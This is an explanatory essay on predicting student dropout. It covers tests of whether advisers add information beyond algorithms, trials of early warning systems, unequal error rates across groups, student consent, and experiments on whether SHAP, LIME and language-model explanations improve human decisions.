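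The score therefore looks slightly more accurate than the doctors. But Alur and colleagues also made 1,000 pairs of patients who were identical on all nine facts, and checked what would have happened if each patient had received the other's decision. The swap would have made the decisions worse in 42 pairs and better in only 2. The doctors could evidently distinguish between patients with the same score. They may, for example, have asked who was taking blood thinners, which the score leaves out. A person can therefore be less accurate than an algorithm and still have useful information that the algorithm doesn't use.

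For advising, let X be the data available to an algorithm, A whether an adviser gave a student a certain kind of advice during a term, and Y the student's later outcome. The hypothesis under test is

A ⊥ Y | X

which means that A is independent of Y given X. Among students with the same X, knowing who received the advice does not help to predict who will do well, so P(Y | A, X) = P(Y | X). This would be true if advisers chose whom to advise using nothing beyond X, and if the advice had no effect.

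Maya and Leo are two hypothetical students who arrive with the same school grades, test scores, college credits and family finances. In their second term, an adviser tells Leo, but not Maya, to correct his schedule. Maya finishes the term with a high grade average and Leo does not. If the adviser knew only their records, she was as likely to pick Maya as Leo. Over many such pairs, the advised student would then do worse than the other about half the time, provided the advice itself had no effect. But if advisers chose students because of information outside the records, such as Leo saying that he was working nights and failing chemistry, the advised student would do worse in clearly more than half of the pairs.

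Students with identical records are rare, so Schechtman and colleagues paired students whose records were as similar as possible in the same term. They made 800 pairs to study grades and 700 to study whether students enrolled for the next term. They then created 1,000 artificial datasets by swapping the advice within randomly chosen pairs, and checked how often the link between advice and outcomes was as strong in an artificial dataset as in the real one. A kind of advice passed this test if such strong links were very rare in the artificial datasets, after a correction for the 40 tests on each outcome (20 kinds of advice, each tested for a link with better and with worse results).

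### The advice that passed

Five kinds of advice passed. The table counts only the informative pairs, in which only one student received the advice and only one reached the outcome.

| Advice | Outcome | Advised student did better | Advised student did worse | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Develop or review a degree plan | Term grades of 3.5 or above | 70 | 41 | 0.040 |
| Make an appointment | Term grades of 3.5 or above | 45 | 76 | 0.040 |
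| Correct the schedule | Term grades of 3.5 or above | 32 | 55 | 0.050 |
| Warning about progress to the degree | Term grades of 3.5 or above | 35 | 63 | 0.050 |
| Recommended schedule | Enrolled next term | 24 | 8 | 0.040 |

Three of the five were associated with worse grades. Advisers probably gave this advice to students who were in trouble for reasons missing from the records, just as doctors see patients who are sicker than average. The advice could also have done harm, but that is less likely.

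The five kinds account for 5,615 of the 8,385 pieces of advice the researchers analysed, or 67%, so Schechtman and colleagues estimate that two out of three interventions were plausibly "expertly targeted". The estimate includes every piece of advice of a kind that passed, even where the adviser was following a routine. For example, advisers recommended a schedule to most students by default, and without that category the share falls to 48%. But the test has little power to detect expertise in rare advice. Advisers referred students to disability services only twice, far too few times for a pattern to appear even if they chose well.

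The list of five also depends somewhat on how the data are analysed. Schedule corrections and progress warnings no longer passed when the researchers added students who might have transferred from elsewhere. Recommended schedules did not pass when they left out the students of one adviser who had kept poor logs, and degree planning passed only when the grade threshold was 3.5. Advice to make an appointment passed all of these checks. None of the 20 kinds of first-year advice passed when the outcome was graduation or enrolment after four years.

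### What the advisers wrote

Advisers could add comments to their logs, and the researchers read 1,594 of them. These comments are the best evidence of what the advisers knew, and they include details that a university database probably does not have fields for. One student had a health condition that made walking difficult, so the adviser looked for classes close together. Another was at college because of pressure from a father who had never been able to go, and the adviser tried to find courses that would inspire the student. A third had no permanent home.

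The comments also show advisers weighing what students told them. One adviser agreed that a student who was uncomfortable in a mathematics course could withdraw and take it in the summer, because the student had already taken summer classes. Another student wanted a "break" from mathematics but needed more credits to stay on track, and the adviser pressed the student to take the course.

Low engagement is a more ordinary explanation for the most robust result in the table. Advisers gave a reason for telling a student to make an appointment in 157 comments, and in 109 of them the reason was low engagement, usually that the student had missed an appointment or had not made one. "I called student because no appointment yet," one wrote. This information is useful, but a computer could record it. The reasons for schedule corrections were more varied and included courses that were too hard, workloads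 that were too heavy or too light, and scholarship conditions.

For comparison, Schechtman and colleagues read the comments on three kinds of advice that had not passed the test. Advice about money mostly concerned unpaid bills that blocked registration, which the university's own records could show. That fits the idea that the test detects when advisers use outside information. Advice to adjust the balance of courses fits less well, because advisers gave much the same reasons for it as for the advice that passed. The researchers think advisers may have used that label inconsistently.

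In most of the logs, advisers gave no reasons. They reviewed degree plans in 2,384 meetings but explained why in only six comments. They gave a reason for recommending a schedule 243 times, and it was always that the student had asked to discuss it. A student who asks about next term's classes probably intends to come back anyway, and this alone could explain the link between schedule recommendations and enrolment. In 81 cases, however, the comments show an adviser fitting the schedule to the student.

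In a short conference version of the paper, Schechtman and colleagues add that one style of advising drew out more information about students and was associated with higher graduation rates. The advisers who used it may have differed in other ways, so this does not show that the style caused the higher rates.

### What the logs cannot prove

Schechtman and colleagues define expertly targeted advice by three conditions. The advice must improve the student's outcome, the adviser must give it because of outside information, and it must help more because of the circumstances this information describes. The nearby classrooms would qualify if they raised the student's grades and would have done less for somebody who could walk easily. Advice that meets all three conditions should pass the test unless two effects happen to cancel exactly, which is unlikely. But advice can also pass without meeting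 them, and the researchers prove that data on records, advice and outcomes can never establish whether advice is expertly targeted.

The proof constructs two situations that produce the same data. Both involve 80 students with identical records. In the first, 40 of them have a hidden problem that advice can solve. The adviser discovers it and advises all 40, who then do well. She also advises 20 of the others, of whom 10 do well. In the second, nobody has a hidden problem, and she advises 60 students at random, of whom 50 do well because the advice suits almost anyone. Either way, the logs contain 60 advised students, 50 of whom did well, and 20 unadvised students who did badly, even though the adviser is an expert only in the first situation.

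The choice of X is a more practical weakness. The researchers matched students on what the university knew at enrollment and left out grades earned since, because the test does not suit data that change every term. An adviser who only looked up last term's grades could therefore appear to have outside information, although software can read grades too. Georgia State's alerts were meant to catch students going off course, so they presumably used such records, and an adviser who followed every alert without thinking might also pass the test. The researchers could not check this because they had neither the risk model nor its past scores.

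The trial cannot separate the effect of the advisers from that of the software, since the treatment group received both alerts and intensive advising. Ithaka S+R notes that Georgia State's ordinary advising also used data and early contact, but less intensively. If so, the two groups differed more in the attention they received than in the technology, and the gain more likely came from the advisers. It is unclear whether their judgment or their smaller caseloads made the difference. A trial could test this by giving all advisers the same number of students but only some of them the alerts.

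Even outside information has no practical value if it leaves the decision unchanged. *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (Shah, Mandal and Azhar, 2026) makes this criticism of tests like that of Alur and colleagues. Suppose a university offers a tutor to every student with an estimated risk above 0.30. If an adviser learns something that lowers her estimate for one student from 0.60 to 0.45, her forecast improves, but the student gets a tutor either way. For another student, a change from 0.35 to 0.25 would reverse the decision. The value of asking the adviser is the average improvement from such reversals, and it is zero if nothing she could learn would move a student across the threshold.

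Shah and colleagues showed this with five radiologists and a model that reads chest X-rays. When the threshold for acting was a probability of one half, the cases where a radiologist's opinion most improved the model's forecast also tended to be those where it helped the decision most. That relationship disappeared when the threshold was five sixths. Among the tenth of cases where radiologist and model disagreed most, the radiologist's opinion would have left the best decision unchanged in an average of 97% of cases.

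The criticism applies less directly to Georgia State, because the logs record what advisers did and not just what they believed. It is still a reason not to read the 67% as a measure of benefit. It also suggests that advisers' time is best spent on students whose plans a conversation could change. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) offers a method for identifying in advance the kinds of cases where human judgment improves an algorithm's forecasts, though better forecasts do not always lead to better decisions.

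### Adding facts and finding faults

Judging by the comments, the advisers' contribution was outside information. They learned about students' illnesses, housing, motivation and plans to transfer, and adjusted their advice accordingly. They did not need to understand the risk predictor to do this. An adviser with time to talk to a student can help the student find nearby classrooms whether the algorithm is a ten-line formula or completely opaque. Advisers can also help students the software has missed, because they meet everyone on their caseload, unlike Ana's counsellor in the earlier example, who worked from a list of flagged pupils.

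The study does not show that advisers detected faults in the model. Its authors had no scores to compare with the advisers' decisions, and the logs had no separate field for disagreement with a score, though an adviser could have mentioned it in a comment. The comments closest to error-checking were about gaps in the data, such as credits from another college that had not yet reached the student's record, or late placement test results. Adding a missing credit corrects an input but, like checking Ana's attendance figure, does not test the model.

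A student's housing crisis doesn't show that the predictor is faulty either. The risk score may have been reasonable given the student's records, and the adviser would have had reason to help whatever the score was. She could use such facts well for years while the predictor overstated the risk for one group of students, as some university models do, and her conversations would give her little reason to suspect it.

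Researchers would need different records to find out whether advisers can catch such errors. Schechtman and colleagues recommend that future trials record the algorithm's outputs and how advisers used them. It would also help if advisers wrote down their own estimate of each student's risk before seeing the score, so that researchers could compare the estimate and the score with what happened.

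## Arguments for and against predicting student performance

Wisconsin's counsellors and Georgia State's advisers worked with forecasts that other people had decided to produce. People also disagree about whether schools should make such forecasts at all, and human review can address some of the objections much better than others.

### The case for prediction

Ana's counsellor has time for only 150 short conversations. If she works through the software's list, she will talk to 60 of the school's 100 future dropouts, compared with about 15 if she picks pupils at random. Limited resources were also the most common justification for prediction in *This is not a data problem* (McConvey and Guha, 2024), which draws on interviews with 33 people at Centennial College, a public college in Ontario. One vice-president said data mattered "so that you're using the right resources to do the right work".

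Forecasts can also help students get support earlier. Dutta (2026) writes in *From Precision Medicine to Precision Education* that teachers at Purdue University in Indiana used to send paper warnings, which often came too late and were too general to change what students did. Dutta wants universities to copy preventive medicine, where doctors look for risks before a patient falls ill. He concedes that experience in medicine also showed that prediction without a validated treatment "produces anxiety, not health".

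In schools without prediction software, teachers and counsellors still make predictions based on hunches. Townsend's counsellor in Wisconsin apparently underestimated her without an algorithm. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) opposes most systems of this kind, but accepts that human judgment is noisy, costly and biased, and that fixed rules tend to be crude. It also points out that on a range of tasks, a simple formula that a person can work out by hand is about as accurate as machine learning. The inconsistency of hunches is therefore a reason to use some formula, but it doesn't justify an opaque one.

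Prinsloo and Slade (2017) argue in *An Elephant in the Learning Analytics Room* that a university that analyses its students' data has an obligation to act on the results, which includes paying for effective help. On this view, leaving the data alone isn't neutral. Ana's school already holds her attendance and marks, so a head teacher who declines to look at them is choosing to find out about her problems later. The obligation depends on being able to help, though, and a school with no tutors gains little from identifying more pupils who need one.

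### Whether a forecast leads to useful help

An accurate forecast may not help the student. Faria, Sorensen and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Getting students on track for graduation*, a study of 37,671 students in their first two years at 73 high schools in three Midwestern states. They randomly chose 37 schools to adopt the Early Warning Intervention and Monitoring System (EWIMS), which combines warning flags with a seven-step routine for staff. The other 36 continued their usual practices for a year.

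| After one year | EWIMS schools | Other schools |
|---|---|---|
| Missed 10% or more of teaching time | 10% | 14% |
| Failed at least one course | 21% | 26% |
| Low grade average (2.0 or below) | 17% | 19% |
| Suspended at least once | 9% | 9% |
| Too few credits to graduate on time | 14% | 14% |

Only the first two differences were statistically significant. They are encouraging because absence and failed courses are good predictors of dropping out, but the trial did not measure graduation. The cause of the differences is also unclear. EWIMS schools did not review their data more often than the other schools or offer more kinds of help. Only two schools used the full model at moderate or high levels, and eight stopped using it during the year, according to *Early Warning Intervention and Monitoring System*, a summary by REL Midwest, the research laboratory that ran the study.

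Mac Iver, Stein and colleagues (2019), in *An Efficacy Study of a Ninth-Grade Early Warning Indicator Intervention*, tested a more expensive version in 41 high schools. Treatment schools got a half-time staff member who brought the warning data to a team of teachers, helped them plan what to do and followed up on the results. This cost about $44,000 per school a year, according to IES, the US Department of Education's research arm. Neither of the two outcomes the researchers had named in advance, attendance and course credits earned, improved significantly. Chronic absence fell, as in the EWIMS trial, but course failure did not. Mac Iver and colleagues think the comparison schools were already doing much the same things, which would hide an effect.

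Both trials tested a package of flags, routines and staff time. *Early warning systems for more effective student counselling in higher education* reports a Dutch experiment that comes closer to testing the forecast itself. It measured the effect of giving counsellors at a large university information about each student's risk. The system identified at-risk students accurately, but dropout did not fall and academic performance did not improve.

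Where flags do help, the students who are struggling most may gain least. CEEP's *Early Warning for Whom?* (2024) summarises a study in which Yusuf Canbolat applied the Wisconsin study's method to a large school district in the south-eastern United States. Flags reduced chronic absence among better-off students by 1.3 percentage points, or 22%, but had no significant effect among disadvantaged students. MDRC's *Addressing Early Warning Indicators*, a randomised trial of 62 schools, found that the Diplomas Now programme increased the share of students with no warning signs. But Education Week (2016) reported no improvement among the two-thirds of new ninth-graders who arrived with poor grades or other warning signs.

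Students flagged by a prediction often get little help. TASO's *New report using learning analytics to prompt student support interventions* describes trials at two English universities in which flagged students were randomly assigned to get either an email about available support or the same email and a phone call. Engagement afterwards was "pretty much identical" in the two groups, according to Wonkhe's *Learning analytics are a part of the what works toolkit*. Because every student in the trials got the email, the trials cannot show whether the email had any effect.

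Intensive help has worked better. Van der Steeg, van Elk and Webbink ran a randomised experiment in Dutch vocational education, reported in *Does intensive coaching reduce school dropout?*, in which a year of coaching cut dropout from 17% to 10%. Marcia Davis, one of Mac Iver's co-authors, told Education Week (2024) that early warning systems make a difference only when coaches help teachers use the data to find "quietly struggling" students, and that the effective coaches she had followed knew all the children's names.

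Universities' own reports of success warrant more caution than these trials. Purdue reported that its Course Signals system, which showed students a red, yellow or green light, had improved retention. Critics replied, as Dutta recounts, that students who stay longer have time to take more courses that use the system. Students who took several such courses would therefore have had higher retention even if the lights had no effect.

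### Why the best forecast can be a poor guide to action

Liu, Barocas and colleagues (2023), in *On the Actionability of Outcome Prediction*, offer a mathematical explanation for these disappointing results. They define the value of a piece of information by what a school can do with it:

action value = expected outcome with the best action − expected outcome with no action − cost of the action

Suppose a college has 160 first-year students, who will return for a second year only if they have enough time to study and a grasp of calculus. A quarter lack time, a quarter lack calculus, and the two problems are independent. So 90 students have neither problem, 30 lack only calculus, 30 lack only time, and 10 lack both. The college can give a student a calculus tutor or a grant that replaces a job, but not both. Each costs half of what the college gains by keeping a student.

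| What the college knows | Correct forecasts | Students tutored | Students kept | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly who will leave | 160 | 70 | 30 | −5 |
| Who fails a calculus test | 130 | 40 | 30 | 10 |
| Who lacks calculus and nothing else | 120 | 30 | 30 | 15 |

The net value is the number of students kept minus half the number tutored. With a perfect forecast, the college tutors 70 students, but 40 of them lack time and will leave anyway, so tutoring nobody would be better. The calculus test predicts who will leave less accurately but better identifies the students a tutor can help. If p is the share of students with each problem, q is 1 − p and c is the cost of help, tutoring everyone the forecast flags is worth pq − (1 − q²)c per student, and tutoring everyone who fails the test is worth pq − pc. The second value is always higher because some students leave without failing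 the test.

Liu and colleagues prove that when outcomes, and the conditions they depend on, are each either good or bad, a perfect forecast is the most useful single piece of information only if the same action would rescue every student who is going to fail. For example, a list of future dropouts would be enough if every one of them needed a tutor and nothing else.

The proof assumes that all information takes the same resources to gather, which favours the test, because a forecast uses records the college already has while a test takes staff and student time. The college can also combine the two. If it flags the 70 students who will leave and then tests them, it can tutor the 40 who fail and give grants to the 30 who pass. It then keeps 60 students for a net value of 25, more than twice that of the test alone. The net value would be higher still if the college could identify the 10 students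 with both problems, because neither tutoring nor a grant will keep them.

A human reviewer can therefore do a lot about this objection. Talking with a flagged student can reveal whether the student lacks money, lacks calculus or, as in an example from Wang and colleagues, is moving to another city. As at Georgia State, the reviewer can do this without understanding the algorithm, but she needs time and some form of help that works for the problem she finds. The Dutch university's counsellors had accurate forecasts, but its researchers suggest that they may also have needed more actionable feedback and recommendations on how to counsel students.

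Dutta recommends models that estimate how much a particular form of help would change a student's chances, rather than how likely the student is to fail. Such models need evidence of what happened to similar students with and without that help, which is hard to collect. *Academically at risk BCom students* (Ho et al., 2026) reviews an unsuccessful 2024 randomised trial of support for at-risk students. The trial's problems included unusable data.

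### Unequal errors

In *Inside the Black Box*, Gándara and colleagues (2024) built models to predict which American students would earn a bachelor's degree. They used a national survey that began in 2002 and the kinds of data that colleges commonly use. The models' errors differed greatly by race.

| | Black | Hispanic | White | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earned a degree, but the model predicted failure (false alarms) | 19% | 21% | 12% | 6% |
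| Did not earn a degree, but the model predicted success (missed cases) | 33% | 28% | 65% | 73% |

If a college rejects applicants who the model predicts will fail, it will turn away about a fifth of the Black and Hispanic applicants who would have graduated, and a smaller share of the others. If it instead offers tutors to the people predicted to fail, it will miss most of the White and Asian students who need one. The researchers tested several standard techniques for reducing bias, but these generally failed to remove the gaps.

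Part of the difficulty is arithmetical. Suppose a system catches the same share t of future dropouts in two groups, and the same share v of its flags is correct in each. If a share d of a group will drop out, the share of its future graduates whom the system wrongly flags is

t × (1 − v)/v × d/(1 − d)

At Ana's school, 10% of pupils will drop out. The system flags 60% of them, and 40% of the pupils it flags do drop out, so it wrongly flags 10% of future graduates. In a group where 25% of pupils will drop out, a system with the same 60% and 40% rates wrongly flags 30% of future graduates. The system works equally well for both groups by these two reasonable standards, yet a future graduate in the second group is three times as likely to be flagged. Wang and colleagues cite theorems to the same effect, which show that when groups have different rates of the bad outcome, a calibrated but imperfect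 score cannot give them equal rates of false alarms.

Wang and colleagues also cite The Markup's findings about Navigate, the product that Georgia State's advisers used. At the University of Massachusetts Amherst, its model was 2.8 times as likely to label Black women high risk as White women, and 3.9 times as likely to label Black men high risk as White men. These ratios don't show how many of the labels were wrong. An employee of EAB, Navigate's vendor, defended the analytics as a way to "highlight these disparities and prod schools to take action". That is a reasonable defence if the school removes the obstacles behind the disparity, but such changes do little for a student who is wrongly labelled in the meantime.

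Ana's counsellor could dismiss false alarms about pupils she knows well. But if she knows some groups of pupils better than others, her corrections could widen the difference in error rates between those groups, and, as in Wisconsin, she would not be able to see this from her own list.

### Labels and the people who read them

Labels may lead staff to expect less of a flagged student, who may then do worse. Dutta describes how a low forecast could lead a university to give a student less support and so cause the failure it predicted. This is plausible, but none of the trials above isolated such an effect. The best evidence comes from the Wisconsin study, which indicates that a red label is unlikely to do great harm to pupils near the threshold. However, the study cannot rule out that some pupils were harmed and that this was offset by help to others.

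There is better evidence that staff sometimes misuse the labels. Lawson and colleagues (2016), in *Identification of 'at risk' students using learning analytics*, describe an Australian university where staff could email students the system had flagged. Some staff sent threatening messages. The case does not measure how the emails affected students' results.

Wang and colleagues cite Mount St. Mary's in the United States, which predicted dropout so that it could remove students early, before they lowered its graduation rate. They add that other colleges have pushed students, especially Black students, from science and mathematics into subjects with lower dropout rates. Such practices can improve a college's figures without improving its teaching. An adviser might still have good reasons to recommend a change of subject, and Dutta would like software to show students where else they could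 succeed, provided the student decides.

In these cases, human review did not protect students, because the harm came from how people used the flag. A counsellor can avoid this harm by using the flag only to offer help. An institution could make that more likely by limiting who sees the scores and banning their use to dismiss students.

### Data that students did not agree to share

Students seldom consent to these forecasts. According to Wang and colleagues, students at universities with Navigate were often unaware that a model was making predictions about them, and they could not see the model or the data behind it. McConvey and Guha found that Centennial stored detailed profiles of students without a clear purpose. One participant said the college had plenty of data but did not yet use much of it. Nobody clearly owned the data or decided how staff should use it.

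One reply is that schools must record attendance and marks anyway, and a teacher doesn't need a pupil's consent to notice that she is failing. Asking for consent could also exclude the students who are struggling most, if they are the least likely to respond. This argument is strongest when ordinary school records are used to make a clear offer of help. It is weaker for clicks on a course website, app activity or credit histories, which students don't usually share to get advice. It is weaker still when the institution also uses the data for its own finances. The vice-president at Centennial who wanted to direct resources well also called data critical to maximising revenue, and the college used student data to forecast enrolment income.

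A counsellor can't consent on Ana's behalf, and the school has already used the data by the time the counsellor sees the score. The counsellor can tell Ana that the score exists, show her the records and ask whether they are right, which would at least make an appeal possible. At Georgia State, students could not see the risk predictor's output, so they depended on their advisers for any such explanation.

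### Failing on their own terms

Wang and colleagues make the broadest case against these systems. They use the term "predictive optimization" for machine learning that predicts people's futures and informs decisions about them. They identified 47 possible examples from 387 reports, articles and web pages, and studied eight closely, including Navigate.

The argument in "Against Predictive Optimization" doesn't depend on any particular theory of justice. Developers promise accuracy, fairness and efficiency, and the paper argues that a system that breaks these promises is illegitimate by its own standards. It lists seven flaws that threaten the promises, including unequal errors and the gap between predicting an outcome and improving it. The flaws arise from the ordinary steps of building such a model, so the paper expects new systems to have them too. It concludes that a school should presume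 a system illegitimate until its developer shows otherwise.

Some of the flaws come from Navigate's definition of dropping out, which varies by college and can mean not enrolling the following autumn, not graduating within four years, or never graduating. Under the first definition, a student who takes a term off to care for a parent counts as a dropout. Models also become less reliable when new students differ from those in the training data, though Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Navigate reduces this problem by fitting a separate model for each college.

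The flaw most relevant to human review is the time it takes to let people challenge a decision. Students need an explanation, access to their data and somebody with time to hear them, which takes up hours that the software was supposed to save. If Ana's counsellor spends an hour on each of her 150 flags instead of ten minutes, the review takes 150 hours instead of 25. An hour with every pupil in the school would take 1,000 hours, so careful review still saves time, but less of it. On this point, Wang and colleagues show that developers exaggerate the savings, but they don't show that a list is useless.

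The evidence about education is also thinner than the general conclusion of "Against Predictive Optimization" suggests. The paper rates the evidence on Navigate as partial or circumstantial for five of the seven flaws, and attributes this largely to secrecy and a lack of research. It also says that its critique applies less strongly when a person uses a score as one of several factors, and that systems which impose burdens need more justification than those which offer opportunities. Its presumption against prediction is convincing when a school uses a score to refuse admission, because an error can deprive somebody of a degree. When a school uses a score to offer tutoring that a student can refuse, it seems enough to ask for evidence that the tutoring works and that the score identifies students who would benefit.

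A human reviewer can't supply that evidence by approving one flag at a time. She can correct facts and hear objections, but she can't make a poorly chosen target meaningful or show that a forecast improves on a simple rule. Wang and colleagues suggest alternatives including simpler models, fixed categories of need, and more resources so that nobody has to ration help. They also propose partial lotteries, in which everyone who meets a minimum standard has a chance of being chosen. A school with 50 tutors and 150 eligible pupils could draw lots to decide which pupils get a tutor. It could then compare those pupils with the rest to learn whether tutoring helped.

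## Explaining predictions to teachers and students

Ana's counsellor finds a flag hard to judge partly because she can't see why the software raised it. An explanation method shows which inputs changed a model's output and by how much, and she can use one without understanding how the model works. Explanations should help her if not seeing the reason is the problem, but experiments so far give only limited evidence that they do.

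### Shapley values

Some of the most popular explanation methods use Shapley values, which were developed in game theory to divide a group's winnings among its players. When these methods explain a prediction about a student, the inputs are the players, and the winnings are the gap between the student's predicted risk and the average predicted risk.

Sam, an invented university student, has poor attendance and low grades. A student who is average on both has a 10% risk of dropping out. With Sam's attendance but average grades, the model gives a risk of 25%. With his grades but average attendance, it gives 20%, and with both of his real values it gives 45%. Sam's risk is 35 percentage points higher than the average student's, and how much of that difference is credited to each input depends on which one the calculation adds first.

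| Order | Attendance adds | Grades add | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attendance first | 25 − 10 = 15 | 45 − 25 = 20 | 35 |
| Grades first | 45 − 20 = 25 | 20 − 10 = 10 | 35 |
| Average of the two | 20 | 15 | 35 |

The Shapley value is the average over all possible orders, so attendance gets 20 points and grades get 15. For an input i, the general formula is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)]

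Here n is the number of inputs, and f(S) is the prediction with the student's own values for the inputs in the set S and average values for the rest. The sum covers every set S that leaves out i. The first bracket is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before i, which is always one half when there are two inputs. The second bracket is the change in the prediction when i is added to S.

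With 40 inputs, about as many as Wisconsin's system used, the full calculation would need more than a trillion predictions for each student. SHAP, a widely used family of methods, therefore usually estimates the values from a sample. It commonly fills in the missing inputs with values from other students' records instead of averages.

The results are easy to misread. Attendance gets 20 points, but if Sam had average attendance, his risk would fall by 25 points, from 45% to 20%. Attendance alone adds 15 points and the other input alone adds 10. The remaining 10 points arise only because Sam has both problems, and the Shapley calculation splits them equally between the two inputs. An adviser who sees one bar of 20 and another of 15 can't tell that the combination matters.

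### Counterfactuals and readable models

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the student's record that would alter the result, such as "with two more submissions the student would not be flagged". It is short and seems to tell the student what to do, but often more than one change would work. If the threshold is 30%, either average attendance or average grades would keep Sam from being flagged, and an adviser who sees only one of these may think it is the only way. Some changes are also impossible, since Sam can't go back and attend September's classes.

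A school can avoid both methods by using a model simple enough to read, such as a rule that flags anyone who has missed more than 10% of classes and failed a course. The counsellor can apply this rule by hand, and it needs no separate explanation that might misrepresent it. Judging by Wang and colleagues' evidence on simple formulas, the school may lose little accuracy.

### Different methods, different reasons

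In *Evaluating the Explainers* (2022), Swamy, Krco and colleagues compared five explanation methods on five online courses from a Swiss university. For each course, they trained a neural network to predict from students' clicks who would pass, then applied every method to the same 100 students. Two methods were versions of SHAP and two were based on counterfactuals. The fifth, LIME, makes many slightly altered copies of a student's record, runs them through the model, and fits a simple formula to the results.

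The two versions of SHAP gave similar explanations, as expected, but LIME differed greatly from all the other methods. In one course, LIME gave no weight to the first weeks, while one of the counterfactual methods identified several important inputs from those weeks. The choice of method affected the explanations much more than the choice of course did. The counterfactual methods took about 30 minutes of computing per student, which would be about 75 hours for the 150 pupils on the list at Ana's school.

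The methods can even differ on whether an input is a good or bad sign. *Trusting the Explainers* (Swamy, Du and colleagues, 2022) later compared them across nine courses. It describes two courses where SHAP treated the number of different quiz problems a student had tried as an important sign of failure, while LIME treated it as neutral or as a sign of success.

Some disagreement between explanation methods is legitimate because they measure different things. Sam's attendance is worth 15 points on its own, 20 by the Shapley calculation and 25 as a counterfactual, and all three figures describe the same model correctly. But a counsellor will probably see only one explanation, and it may depend on a choice of method that she knows nothing about.

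Researchers cannot easily tell which method is best, because nobody has a list of the true reasons for a neural network's prediction. In the earlier study, Swamy and colleagues tested three methods on a course whose instructor had mapped which weeks built on which. Week five built on week four, and all three methods gave weight to what students had done in week four. Week nine built on weeks five and six, but LIME missed this. The test is weak because a model can predict well without using the earlier weeks, and a correct explanation of that model would leave them out.

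### Asking instructors which explanation they trust

For *Trusting the Explainers*, the researchers also interviewed 26 university teachers of scientific and technical subjects, the first five as a pilot. The other 21 each considered two courses and, for each course, saw three unlabelled charts of what mattered for passing or failing. SHAP produced one chart and LIME another. The researchers deliberately made the third misleading by turning signs of passing into signs of failing. The table converts the published percentages into numbers of teachers.

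| Course | Trusted SHAP most | Trusted LIME most | Trusted the false chart most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming, partly in class | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Programming, fully online | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Numerical analysis | 6 | 0 | 5 |
| Geomatics | 0 | 9 | 2 |

The teachers chose the false chart 12 times out of 42, compared with about 14 expected by chance. Only three of the 21 teachers chose the same method for both courses. Swamy and colleagues suggest that the teachers trusted whichever chart fitted their existing beliefs. This is plausible, but the inputs that teachers had picked beforehand agreed with their chosen chart in only 26% of cases.

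Eighteen of the 21 could still use the researchers' findings to suggest at least one improvement to a course, such as spreading the problems more evenly. Nobody tested whether these suggestions would help students. The charts showed averages for a whole course, and the researchers think explanations may work better for individual students, whom a teacher might know.

### Whether explanations improve decisions

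In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) asked 283 people from an online panel to predict which Portuguese university students would drop out. Each person judged 15 students, first from the record alone and then after seeing the software's prediction, which was right for 11 of the 15. Some people saw no explanation, while the others saw the importance of each input as coloured highlighting, a bar chart or text.

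People were right in 65.5% of cases before seeing the prediction and 72.3% afterwards, about the same as the software's 73%. When the software disagreed with them, they switched to its answer 48% of the time if it was right and 34% of the time if it was wrong. They could therefore partly tell good predictions from bad ones, but the explanations did not clearly improve this ability. Text explanations were the most persuasive. Among people with no experience of AI, those who saw text switched 77% of the time when the software was right and 73% of the time when it was wrong.

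Many participants barely read the explanations, spending less than five seconds on one in 45% of cases. The researchers had hidden an instruction in one explanation telling readers to choose the wrong answer, and 87% of those who passed an ordinary attention check missed it. The researchers concede that they made it too hard to notice. It appeared in the easiest case, where the software agreed with everyone's first choice, and participants generally took about half as long when the software agreed with them. Those who decided quickly were no less accurate, so skipping the explanation may have been a sensible use of time. But a reviewer who reads explanations only when she disagrees with the software will rarely catch a mistake that they have both made.

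*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether explanations written by a language model help people make more accurate predictions. Half of the 320 participants predicted whether secondary pupils would pass a course, and the other half predicted people's incomes. They saw GPT-4o's prediction, either alone or with an explanation it had written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. No style made people significantly more accurate than the prediction alone. With neutral explanations, people followed the model significantly more often, and further analysis suggested that much of the increase came from cases where the model was wrong.

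Marusich and colleagues note that an earlier meta-analysis of more conventional explanations also found that such explanations often fail to improve on predictions alone. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports an experiment outside education in which participants were right 37.0% of the time unaided, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer, and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation, though by then they had become more confident.

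### Familiar inputs and trust

An explanation can only be as clear as the inputs it lists. In *Human-crafted Features in Machine Learning Increase Trust but Risk Over-reliance*, Tang and Bosch tested three kinds of input on 179 American college students, who predicted whether other students would pass. Experts devised one set, which included the number of tests on which a student beat the class average. Two programs, Featuretools and TSFRESH, generated the others. One TSFRESH input measured the trend in a student's average number of mouse clicks over groups of five actions.

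The researchers chose models that were right 70% to 75% of the time for all three kinds of input. The averages below add up to 12 for each kind, so they seem to cover 12 decisions per participant.

| Inputs | Correct decisions | Wrong predictions accepted | Correct predictions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-crafted | 8.71 | 2.41 | 0.88 |
| Featuretools | 7.89 | 2.34 | 1.76 |
| TSFRESH | 6.77 | 1.81 | 3.42 |

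Participants trusted the human-crafted inputs most from the start. They accepted more wrong predictions with these inputs than with TSFRESH's, which is the over-reliance that the paper's title refers to. But they also rejected far fewer correct predictions, so they made the most correct decisions overall. For a school choosing among the three types of input, the human-crafted ones are the best.

Participants would have been right about 8.4 to 9 times out of 12 if they had accepted every prediction, and on average they did no better than that, even with the inputs they understood best. They saw SHAP charts in the last stage of each task, but the stages always came in the same order, so the study can't isolate the charts' effect.

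### Experiments with teachers

Participants in the experiments above had the same student record as the software and nothing else. Ana's counsellor has outside information, so an explanation could be more useful to her. If she learns that attendance accounts for most of Ana's score, she can connect this with the broken leg and discount the flag. None of those experiments tested this kind of reasoning.

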